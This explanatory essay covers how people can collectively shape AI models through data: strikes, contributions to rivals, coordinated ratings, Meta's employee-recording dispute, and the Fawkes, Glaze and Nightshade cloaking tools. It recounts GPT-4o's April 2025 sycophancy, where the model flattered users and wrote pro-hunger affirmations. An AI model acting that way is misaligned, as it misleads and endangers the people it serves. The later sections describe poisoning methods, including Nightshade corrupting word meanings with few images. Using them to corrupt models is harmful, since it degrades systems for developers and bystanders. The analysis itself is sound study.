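# How users and workers coordinate to change AI models through the data they supply

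## How what people do becomes what a model learns

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns from examples, and most of those examples come from people. People write web pages, chat with the model, press a thumbs-up button under an answer, grade answers for pay, or do office work while software records the screen. Few of them intend to teach a model anything. Over the past several years, though, artists, workers and researchers have started to ask what would happen if people worked together to teach models deliberately.

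A collective here is a group of people who agree on how each of them will change, withhold or supply data to affect a model. Illustrators who agree to alter their pictures before posting them are a collective, as would be a few thousand chatbot users who agreed to give low ratings to a certain kind of answer. Whether a collective succeeds depends on which data reach the model, at what stage they reach it, and who can block the data before then.

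### How training works

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large collections of text or images, much of it from the web. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's guesses are nearly random. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, and over millions of sentences its guesses come to match how people write. The model also picks up facts, because learning that Paris is the capital of France helps it predict text about France, and it picks up prejudices in the same way.

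After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant and sets most of its manner and values. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

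Some of those ratings typically come from a reward model. Developers collect preference data, such as people's choices between two answers or their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and train a second model to predict such judgements. This reward model can then score huge numbers of answers that no person will ever read. Each human rating used to train it therefore affects the scores of other answers, as well as the one the person rated.

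### Five routes into a model

Web pages are the oldest and slowest route. OpenAI collects freely accessible pages, including forum posts and blogs, and filters out material such as hate speech, adult content and spam. A website's owner can keep out OpenAI's collector, GPTBot, through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages that automated collectors should leave alone. Someone who posts on another company's forum can't edit that file, so the decision to withhold the post belongs to the site's owner. The developer then decides which collected documents enter a training set, using a series of filters called a curation pipeline. heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025) cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. A page posted today may therefore not affect a model for a year or two, if it ever does.

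Chatbot users have some control over whether their conversations train future models. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default. Anthropic long did not train on consumer chats, but its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets each user choose whether to allow it. For users who agree, the company keeps chats for five years instead of 30 days, which it explained by the long development cycle of its models. Whatever users choose, Anthropic may still use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training*. Users who allow training have no say in which chats the company picks or what it trains the model to learn from them.

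A thumbs rating shares more of a conversation than most users probably realise. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rated answer, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's account before using the feedback. Removing the link protects privacy, but it may also make it harder to detect later that a batch of ratings came from one group. Ratings can affect a model quickly because developers use them in post-training, which they repeat far more often than pretraining. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it entered ChatGPT in May 2024, each with new post-training, so the delay between a rating and its effect is months, perhaps less.

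Developers also pay people to write example answers and grade the model's answers, often through intermediaries such as Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. This work goes straight into post-training, so each worker probably has more influence on a model than a casual user does. But workers have less freedom to use that influence, because the client writes the instructions and can discard work that departs from them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, includes the headings "Lack of control over work" and "unclear evaluation metrics". *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that freelancers on Outlier may have to accept identity checks and screen monitoring to get paid work. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this with European regulators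 in October 2026. Scale AI rejects the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them.

The newest way to collect training data is to record people at work. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional snapshots of their screens. According to a Reuters report in The Irish Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company wanted to build agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, but its models still had trouble with things like drop-down menus. An internal memo told staff they could help "simply by doing their daily work". At first they could not opt out. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*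 (2026), more than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. Some worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents on their screens, and others that they were training their replacements. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

Meta halted the tool on 22 June to investigate a leak, after an engineer found that people across the company could read the collected data, including private conversations. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) also reports this sequence. It is hard to say how much the petition contributed, but Meta did indicate that participation would be optional if the programme came back, which is much of what the staff had wanted. By mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not explained whether the recordings ever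 trained a model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this route has had an effect, or how long it takes to have one.

A web page can also change a chatbot's answer without any training. Many chatbots search the web while composing a reply. The software fetches a few pages and places their text next to the user's question, and the model uses that text to answer. The model's weights don't change, so a user who asks the same question with search turned off gets the old answer, and the effect ends once the page goes offline. Stunts that seem to show how easily one person can change an AI model, such as a journalist's spoof page about hot-dog eating, mostly work this way. They manipulate what people read without changing what the model has learned.

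### A worse model, a changed fact, a changed value

A group that reaches the training data can change a model in quite different ways. Suppose the residents of a river valley want to influence chatbots' answers about a planned dam. If they take down everything they have written about the river, they may make a future model worse, because it will have less information about the valley and make more mistakes about it. If they instead publish hundreds of pages claiming that the dam failed an inspection, and a model learns the claim, they will have changed one fact or association in the model and left the rest much as it was.

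A change in the model's values would be larger. Model values are a model's settled tendencies to favour, refuse, praise or condemn things, as distinct from its facts and skills. The residents would have changed those values if the model came to give displaced families more weight relative to cheap electricity whenever the question arose, including for dams that nobody in the valley had heard of.

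The computer science paper *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) drew part of this distinction before chatbots became common. It separates campaigns that degrade a system's general performance from "shilling", in which people give a recommender system false data so that it promotes a particular product. Its example of a coordinated effort aimed at a single association is the campaign that attached sexually explicit search results to the name of Rick Santorum, a former US senator. The paper deals mainly with recommenders, search engines and image classifiers, which have little that could be called values, and its scheme does not include the third effect.

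Lowering a model's general quality, planting a fact in it and changing its values should be treated separately, because success at one is weak evidence of success at another. For example, an artist who gets an image model to draw cats when asked for dogs has not changed the model's values concerning artists. A general loss of quality shows up as lower scores across many tests, while a planted fact shows up in answers to one question and closely related ones. Detecting a changed value requires asking about matters the campaign never touched and checking whether the answers have all moved in the same direction.

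Pretraining supplies most of what a model knows, so facts and associations are the natural target for people who publish on the web. Post-training mostly shapes the model's values, so people who supply ratings or paid labels can influence those more directly. This division is rough, since pretraining text also carries attitudes.

### What a group can do

The simplest thing a group can do is withhold data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data together to weaken a system or put pressure on its owner. A strike can be partial. Vincent and colleagues suggest that an Amazon customer might keep buying things but stop leaving reviews. Deleting data is harder than withholding it, because a company can erase the records but keep the model weights it trained on them. In 2021, however, the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition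 models it had built from them. A strike can target one part of a system, such as recommendations for a single film genre, but it still makes the model worse, and the strikers usually feel the effect most.

People can also deliberately give their data to a competitor or project they support, a practice called conscious data contribution. Vincent and colleagues interpret Reddit users' move to the rival sites Voat and Snapzu in 2015 as an example. Common Ground's *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems* (2026), which came out of a workshop on resistance to algorithmic harm, adds academics' move from Twitter to Bluesky. Each further batch of data improves a model less than the one before, so a few thousand people who switch from a large company to a small rival may help the rival's model a great deal while barely affecting the large company's.

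Altering data covers the widest range of actions. Data poisoning means supplying data designed to make a model learn something its developer does not intend. One crude method is to leave a playlist of pop music running in an empty room so that the recommender wrongly predicts the tastes of people who hate pop. Other methods need specialised software. Image cloaking, for example, changes a picture in ways people barely notice so that a model misclassifies it or cannot learn from it. Common Ground lists two such tools for artists, Glaze and Nightshade, and one for photographs of faces, Fawkes. Altered data can also be accurate. In the Decline Now campaign, drivers for the delivery company DoorDash agreed to turn down badly paid orders so that the system would raise its offers. The drivers did refuse the orders, and they changed their behaviour in this way because they knew an algorithm would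 respond to it.

Rating together is the last of the four, and *Data Leverage* does not list it separately. It could count as poisoning if the ratings are insincere and as contribution if they are honest, but it deserves separate treatment because the ratings feed into the reward signals that shape a model's character. For example, a group that agrees to mark down condescending answers, and rates sincerely, supplies no false data and withholds none, yet it still influences those signals. The best public evidence that such influence can matter comes from a case that nobody organised.

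### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then its most widely used model. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) collects some of the screenshots that circulated. One user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT reassured him that he had prioritised what mattered to him. Another said that a vase reminded him of a photograph, and ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". It also wrote affirmations in praise of hunger for a user who requested them while posing as someone with an eating disorder.

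Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the problem. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to placing too much weight on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller and more careful account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their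 clicks probably amplified the shift. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI missed the sycophancy in testing for a related reason. The new version did well on automated evaluations, but none of the ones used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version, which is unsurprising because it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their reports against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

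This was a change in values by the definition above, although OpenAI wrote mostly about "personality" and "behavior". The model had acquired a general tendency to praise and agree, rather than a specific false belief, and it applied that tendency to vases, trolleys and hunger alike. No one had asked for this change. Each click rated a single answer, and the people clicking had no common plan, only a mild shared taste for agreement. A 2022 study by Anthropic had already found that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it.

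Retellings of the episode often overstate how much is known about the effect of the ratings by themselves. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account gives results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would settle the matter. The case makes it likely that ratings can shift a model's character, but leaves open by how much. It also falls well short of showing that a group could do this on purpose. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so ten thousand organised raters would have been 0.002 per cent of them. Their share of the ratings could have been much larger, since OpenAI didn't say how many users ever rate responses. But the accidental shift came from a great many people with similar preferences, and a group with an unusual aim would have to counteract their ratings. OpenAI also controlled the weight of the signal throughout. It had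 decided to include the ratings in training, and when it disliked the result it restored the old model within about a day.

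## The view that people who supply data may bargain with it

OpenAI could decide how much weight to give GPT-4o's thumbs ratings, but it had to get them from its users. Most AI companies similarly depend on other people's data. Computer scientists including Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Hanlin Li argue that this dependence gives the public bargaining power. In their view, people who supply data do part of a company's work, so they may stop, or do the same work for someone else, until the company changes what they object to.

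### Data as labour

Technology companies have tended to treat data as a by-product of people using their services. In the late 2010s, economists and others proposed instead that data is labour, that it deserves payment, and that "data unions" should negotiate for the people who produce it. On this view, people do a little of this work each time they click on a search result, rate a film or post a comment. Vincent and colleagues start from this idea.

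Supplying data, like housework, is work that is easy to overlook, but tech companies' products depend on it. Vincent, Hecht and Sen point out in *Data Strikes* (2019) that Google uses clicks to train its ranking of search results. One experiment found that Google's results became much less useful without links to Wikipedia, which volunteers write. Vincent called every customer of a tech company "in a sense an employee of that company" in Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

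Employees who think their employer is behaving badly may stop working, and few people would demand that they first prove their case. Data strikers are in a similar position. They deceive nobody and break no promise, since they never agreed to write reviews or leave their browsing history visible. They can also keep using the service, which matters to people who depend on it. Vincent, Hecht and Sen compare them to someone who can only afford the cheapest pizza chain and wants to protest against it while still eating there. Boycotts have mostly attracted the better off, so a protest that doesn't require giving up the service would let more people take part.

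The analogy has weak points. Users get a service in return for their data, and most don't rely on supplying it for their income. Unlike factory goods, which are sold once, data can be copied, so a company can keep training on last year's clicks even after the people who made them have stopped. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) allows for such differences by sorting data work along several dimensions, including how easily a company can replace the data and "livelihood overlap", or how far the activity is also the way someone earns a living. Li's dissertation, *Democratizing Power in Tech* (2022), had already grouped users and paid crowd workers together as "data producers" because both groups often have no control over what companies build from their data.

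The moral argument mostly holds despite these objections, because it doesn't really depend on users being workers. Someone who owes a company no reviews may stop writing them for any reason. It is much less certain that stopping gives them any power, and on that question the differences between a user and an employee matter a great deal.

### Three ways to apply pressure

Vincent and colleagues use the term "data leverage" for the power people have because a company's technology depends on their data. People can exert it by harming that technology, by helping a competitor's, or by threatening to do either. Vincent and colleagues compare data strikes, data poisoning and conscious data contribution as follows.

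| | Difficulty of taking part | Legal and ethical risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate | Lower | Moderate; small groups achieve little |
| Data poisoning | Higher | Higher | Moderate; small groups may achieve a lot, unless the company catches them |
| Conscious data contribution | Lower | Moderate | Moderate; small groups may achieve a lot, with diminishing returns for large ones |

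Contribution is easiest because people can keep using the service they are protesting against, though they may need an export tool or a law that makes companies hand over users' data in a usable form. A strike is harder because people struggle to give up technology that benefits them, and some describe leaving social media in terms of addiction. Poisoning can take time, bandwidth and technical skill. Machine learning researchers and other technologists are best able to do it, and they already have more power than most people.

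Ranking these tactics by legal and ethical risk gives a different order. People need almost no legal support to withhold data, but they usually need it to have old data deleted. Contributing data can expose other people, as when someone's genetic data reveals information about their relatives, and it can improve a technology that does harm. Poisoning data is deceptive, may be illegal, and can hurt bystanders. For example, someone who lies on a dating site makes other people's matches worse as well as their own.

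Vincent and colleagues suggest that people who poison data could bargain by demanding a concession in return for the "antidote". This looks uncomfortably like a ransom demand, and the argument from labour doesn't support it well, because the right to stop work doesn't include a right to spoil the product. The case for bargaining through strikes and contributions is much stronger. Northwestern University's *What if we could check big tech* (2021), a plain-language account of the framework, acknowledges that a strike large enough to bring down a major search engine may be too hard to organise, but suggests that a group could help a competitor instead.

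### Simulated strikes

Vincent, Hecht and Sen tested the idea on two datasets from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings long used in research on recommender systems. One had a million ratings from 6,040 people, and the other had 20 million ratings. They simulated strikes by 0.01 to 99 per cent of users, choosing strikers at random, removing all their ratings and training the recommender on the rest. Strikers then used the service as guests with no history, so they saw films ranked by average rating. The researchers also simulated boycotts, in which people deleted their ratings and stopped using the service.

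To measure the damage, they invented a score called "surfaced hits". For each user, the researchers count the films in the test data that the user gave at least four stars, and call this number *n*. They then take the *n* test films that the system ranks highest for that user and count how many of those the user gave at least four stars, which is *h*. The score is the sum of *h* over all users divided by the sum of *n*, so a perfect recommender gets 100 per cent. A boycotter's *h* is zero because the system no longer recommends them anything.

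With everyone's ratings, the recommender scored 77.4 per cent on the smaller dataset. A strike by 30 per cent of users lowered the score to 76.7 per cent, while a boycott of the same size lowered it to 53.9 per cent. Counting the boycotting users as zero would alone lower the score to about 54 per cent, so the missing data contributed very little.

The strike's effect looks larger when compared with the benefit of personalisation. MovieLens users rate films generously, so even a system that shows everyone the same list scores about 76 per cent. Personalisation adds only 1.4 percentage points, and the strike removed about half of that. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reported that such a strike could cut the system's accuracy by 50 per cent. This is a serious misreading, because the score itself fell by less than one percentage point.

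Vincent, Hecht and Sen argue that a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money, and cite Netflix, where personalisation accounted for about $1 billion in revenue. They may be right, but they had no sales figures to test how much revenue a strike would cost.

On the larger dataset, a strike by 30 per cent of users removed 37 per cent of the benefit of personalisation, and the loss fell almost entirely on the strikers. People who had not joined lost 4.2 per cent of their benefit, compared with 25.4 per cent in the smaller dataset. The strike would have needed 77 per cent of users to hurt non-strikers as badly as it did in the smaller dataset. A large dataset contains many people with similar tastes, so other people's ratings still contain most of the patterns found in the strikers' ratings.

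Strikers can have more effect by recruiting people who resemble each other. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the score fell by 0.38 per cent for the remaining women and by 0.09 per cent for the other non-strikers. When horror fans went on strike, the effect on similar users was about seven times as large as on others, and when under-18s did, it was about nine times as large. These losses are still tiny, but a horror fan who gets bad recommendations might switch to another service, which would cost the company more than the score indicates.

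### Deleting data from a trained model

Both the 2019 simulations and the later work on contribution assume that the company trains a new model without the strikers' data, but in practice it may not. A model's weights combine the effects of millions of examples, and deleting one person's records after training does not change the weights. Vincent and colleagues call keeping the weights after such a deletion "data laundering".

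A deletion strike can therefore affect only the next model, unless a regulator forces the company to destroy the current one, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in the 2021 facial recognition case. A company that retrains may still lose little if the new model can learn the same things from other people's data.

Strikers against a recommender immediately worsen their own recommendations, because the system can't personalise without their history. Most of the 37 per cent loss on the larger MovieLens dataset comes from this. A chatbot can answer most questions without knowing anything about the person asking, so a strike against one probably wouldn't have even this effect. The MovieLens results therefore probably overstate what the same share of users could do to a chatbot.

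### Giving data to a competitor

The diminishing returns that weaken strikes help a small competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one with only the data protesters gave it. They tried four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting what Pinterest users would interact with, sorting photographs into ten classes and detecting toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. Participation ranged from 1 to 50 per cent of users. For photographs and comments, it was measured as a share of the data because those datasets didn't identify users.

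They measured how far the small company had caught up as (*small* − *baseline*) / (*large* − *baseline*), where each term is a model's performance and the baseline is roughly what a company could do with almost no data. A result of 0.8 means the small company has made 80 per cent of the large company's improvement over the baseline.

When 5 per cent of users contributed data, the small company closed at least half of the gap with the large company in all four tasks. When 20 per cent contributed, it closed at least 80 per cent of the gap in every task, including 90 per cent on the Pinterest task. Its image classifier was then right 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing, and its film predictions were about as good as those of the best systems of 2008. Also deleting the same data from the large company closed at most another 5 per cent of the gap, even when 30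 per cent of users took part.

These figures count only people whose data the small company has. For the two recommenders, Vincent and Hecht also tested performance on people who might not have contributed, and the steep early gains disappeared. Performance rose in a straight line with participation because people who had supplied no data got generic recommendations. A small service could therefore satisfy its supporters quickly but still struggle to attract other users.

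The study also used models that were cheap to train, and Vincent and Hecht acknowledge that a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, may be too expensive to study this way. This limits what their results imply about chatbots. A small developer would benefit from having a fifth of ChatGPT's conversations, but would still have to pay for the computing power to train on them. When people contribute to shared resources such as Wikipedia instead, the richest companies may gain most, because they can afford to train the largest models on them.

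### Free-riding

Any campaign of this kind has a free-rider problem, because people can benefit from it without taking part. Suppose subscribers to a streaming service strike until it stops selling their viewing histories. If they win, subscribers who never joined get the same privacy and will have had good recommendations throughout. Each subscriber therefore has a reason to let the others strike. The MovieLens simulations make the problem look worse, since in a large system nearly all the harm falls on the strikers themselves. Strikes by similar people have a further problem, because the non-strikers they hurt most are those they would most like to recruit.

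Surveys suggest that many people are willing to take part. In one that Vincent and colleagues cite, 30 per cent of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of a technology in protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so. But people often don't follow through. A study of people who deleted the dating app Grindr found that only a minority tried to close their accounts or remove their personal data. The researcher Ali Alkhatib told MIT Technology Review that "collective action is really hard", and the 2019 simulations don't address how to organise a strike.

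Trade unions have the same problem, which they reduce through dues, strike funds and the social pressure of a shared workplace. Scattered users of a website have none of these. Vincent and colleagues propose browser extensions that would make joining a campaign easier and show participants how much data the company had lost. The extensions might help, but showing participants their progress seems unlikely to make up for the lack of a strike fund.

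Groups may also pursue conflicting goals. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers groups on one platform with very different motives, including fans who want a recommender to promote a little-known artist. Hate groups can organise too, and Vincent and colleagues admit there is no clear-cut way to prevent them from using the same methods.

### What Meta's employees won

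Employees of one company are easier to organise than strangers, as the petition against Meta's recording software, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), showed. In early June 2026, when the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, Meta made concessions. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, citing an internal memo seen by the BBC, reports that staff could now request an exemption, as well as use half-hour pauses in the recording. But HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) describes the exemptions as limited to staff who handled sensitive work, and Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. The protesters still demanded that the company "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever", according to Business Standard.

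The leak that led Meta to halt the programme on 22 June also exposed performance data and transcriptions, according to The Next Web. Meta says it has suspended the programme rather than cancelled it.

The protest probably won the pauses and the exemptions. Meta offered them after weeks of complaints, almost three weeks before it suspended the programme, and no other explanation is as plausible. The suspension itself resulted from the leak. Meta had refused to scrap the programme under pressure from staff, and it stopped recording only when it had a security failure to investigate. The leak did strengthen the petitioners' case, because they had warned about the recording of sensitive material. Meta now expects to make participation optional if the programme returns, and the protest and the leak probably both contributed to that change.

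The case supports the claim that people can win better terms for supplying data. It's weaker evidence for data leverage in particular, because the employees put pressure on Meta without first withholding their data. As far as anyone outside Meta knows, no model got worse. The pauses could have become a data strike if thousands of people had used them all day, but Meta halted the programme within three weeks of offering the pauses.

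### Paid raters and labellers

People who rate and label data for a living are the clearest example of data workers, but they have less job security than Meta's permanent staff. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some raters had been organising with the Alphabet Workers Union, and two filed complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board alleging that the company had dismissed them unfairly. Computer Weekly reported in early 2025 that data workers in Kenya had launched the Data Labelers Association to seek fair pay and mental health support.

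These campaigns concern how companies treat workers, rather than what the models learn. Raters could in principle bargain over both, since their judgements are used directly in post-training and a coordinated stoppage would interrupt the supply. Vincent and Hecht note that crowd workers have organised successfully before. But a rater who stops work loses income at once, unlike a Netflix subscriber who joins a data strike, and the contractor may hire someone else.

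### Substitutes

A strike only puts pressure on a company that can't easily get the same data elsewhere, and developers increasingly can. Many use synthetic data, which software generates, such as the model-written responses in OpenAI's post-training. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model makes some of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make. Internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically, which would weaken the raters' bargaining position if it worked.

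Synthetic data is most useful where a computer can check the result, such as whether a generated program passes its tests. It is much less useful for finding out what film fans enjoyed this month or how office staff use a drop-down menu. Meta justified recording its employees on these grounds, telling them that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". But Meta could presumably have paid contractors to let it record their screens instead. A company that needs human data only has to replace the people who have stopped cooperating.

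Bargaining power therefore depends heavily on how unusual someone's data is. Specialists have considerable leverage if few others can supply their judgements, but most chatbot users have very little because their conversations resemble millions of others. Vincent, Hecht and Sen warn that companies could simulate data strikes themselves to find which groups matter least to an algorithm's performance, and then ignore those groups' demands. If those groups were minorities, data bargaining would give no say to some of the people with the strongest complaints.

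## The view that cloaking one's own work is self-defence

An illustrator with a recognisable style has data that nobody else can supply, but developers rarely need to bargain for it because they can copy the pictures from the web. Since 2020, a group of computer scientists at the University of Chicago has released free software that alters pictures before their owners post them. Fawkes alters photographs of faces to defeat facial recognition, and Glaze alters artworks to stop image generators from imitating their style. Nightshade alters pictures to make a generator trained on them learn the wrong meaning for a word.

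The group and many artists see cloaking their own work as self-defence. They think people may do what they like to their own pictures, and that anyone who takes those pictures without consent has to accept the result.

### The case for cloaking

According to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), someone can imitate an artist by fine-tuning an open image model (training it further) on as few as 20 of the artist's works, in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away. After professional artists contacted Shan's group in Chicago in September 2022, the group surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists. Of the artists, 97 per cent expected such imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. Many also objected to the copying itself. One wrote that they "would have no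 problem" if artists gave permission and got paid.

Self-defence is easier to justify when there is no milder option, and artists have few. They could stop posting, but over 95 per cent of those surveyed show their work online, and many find commissions that way. About half of those who show work online expected to post less or take work down, and over half of that group thought this would significantly damage their careers. Artists could also try to block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) question whether they have the knowledge and control to do so in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, which two of Glaze's makers co-wrote. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* reports that most lack access to the necessary tools or don't know how to use them. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which pages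 they should avoid.

Self-defence should also hurt only the person responsible, and here Fawkes and Glaze do quite well. Viewers barely notice the alteration, and a company that doesn't train on the picture loses nothing. The fit isn't perfect, because a cloak can't distinguish a company that ignored an artist's wishes from a student who downloaded a public dataset in good faith. A website's terms may also have given a developer permission that the artist never knowingly granted. Still, the damage is small, since the student merely ends up with a model that can't imitate one artist. (Whether the law agrees is a separate question.)

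### How a cloak works

An image model uses a component called a feature extractor, written Φ, to convert each picture into a long list of numbers called its features. The model treats pictures with similar features as alike, even if they look different to a person. A cloak changes a picture's pixels to shift its features far from their original values.

Suppose Alice wants to post a photograph *x* of herself. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, start from an ideal version of the problem, which is to choose the change *δ* that does the following:

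maximise Dist(Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(*x*)), subject to |*δ*| < *ρ*

Dist is the distance between two sets of features, |*δ*| measures how visible the change is, and *ρ* is the limit on visibility. The software looks for the change that makes the photograph as different as possible to the model while keeping it looking nearly the same to a person.

In practice Fawkes aims at a target. It takes a photograph *t* of someone whose features are very different from Alice's and solves a slightly different problem:

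minimise Dist(Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(*t*)), subject to |*δ*| < *ρ*

The altered photograph still looks like Alice, but its features are close to the other person's. Having a target makes the search faster and avoids extreme features that a company could easily spot. The software finds *δ* by repeatedly making slight adjustments to the pixels that bring the features closer to the target's. A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to see individually can add up to a large shift in the features.

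When a company trains a model on the cloaked photographs, the model learns to associate Alice's name with the wrong features. It still identifies the cloaked photographs correctly, so the company doesn't notice a problem. But when a street camera captures Alice's real face, her features don't match the ones the model learned for her, and it identifies her as somebody else.

Glaze and Nightshade solve essentially the same problem with other targets. In Glaze, *t* is the same artwork in a different style, and in Nightshade it is a picture of something else.

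### Faces, styles and words

Shan and Wenger's team built Fawkes to counter companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photos for facial recognition. In their tests, Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95 per cent of the time. They also trained commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on cloaked photos of themselves, and none then recognised them in uncloaked photos.

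Those figures depend on users cloaking nearly everything. When half the training photos were uncloaked, protection stayed above 80 per cent, but only with an added, made-up identity. Friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of people, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a company with enough of these pictures can overcome the cloak.

An artist's style is harder to disguise than a face. An image generator's features record objects, positions and colours as well as style, and Fawkes worked poorly against generators because most of the small change it was allowed to make affected features other than style. Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in another style, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting. It then moves the original's features towards those of the copy. Both pictures show the same scene, so they differ mostly in style.

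To test Glaze, the team fine-tuned two image models on work by four living artists and 195 historical ones, then asked artists to compare the imitations with the originals. When Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, imitated the living artists, raters judged the artist safe from imitation in 4.6 per cent of ratings without Glaze and 94.3 per cent with it. Even when artists had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, 87.2 per cent of raters judged the protection successful. Over 92 per cent found the visible changes small enough not to spoil the art.

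Nightshade affects far more people than Glaze because it is meant to corrupt the base model that everyone uses, whereas Glaze interferes with an imitator who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Nightshade* that even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. Only about 0.1 per cent go with the word "dog", for instance. Someone who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" therefore has to outweigh only the dog pictures.

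The crude way to change a word's meaning in a model is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 pictures, and anyone checking the captions could see that they were wrong. A Nightshade picture looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, but the features a model extracts from it are those of a cat. Fifty pictures of this kind had a high probability of making SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, draw a cow when someone asked for a car. The damage also spread to related words, such as from "fantasy art" to "dragon". After about 250 separate attacks on different words, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful images.

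Shan and colleagues examined a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, in which a word found in 0.04 per cent of captions still has 240,000 pictures. Fifty altered pictures, however potent, seem unlikely to outweigh those in a full training run. The result is easier to believe when a developer updates an existing model with a smaller batch of new pictures, which is one of the two situations the team considered.

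The self-defence argument is also weaker for Nightshade, because the tool can affect people who may have taken nothing from anyone, such as a user who asks a poisoned model for a car and gets a cow. On its website, the Chicago group describes Glaze as a defensive tool and Nightshade as an offensive one, and justifies Nightshade as a way to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive. That justification relies on deterrence, so it needs evidence that companies are deterred.

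### When trainers adapt

A cloak has to keep working for as long as copies of the picture exist. The picture's owner can't alter copies that others have saved, while a company can try again with every new model. This imbalance is central to the criticism in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021). The paper found that a company could train a model to resist both Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool, or could wait, because newer facial recognition models could recognise people despite cloaks made to fool older ones. *Oriole* (2021) also warned that Fawkes might be vulnerable to attacks that use full knowledge of a model's inner workings.

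In January 2021, Fawkes's developers reported that Microsoft had changed its facial recognition service and that Fawkes, which had beaten the service completely the year before, had become less effective against it. They later released a stronger version, but it couldn't help people whose photographs companies had already copied.

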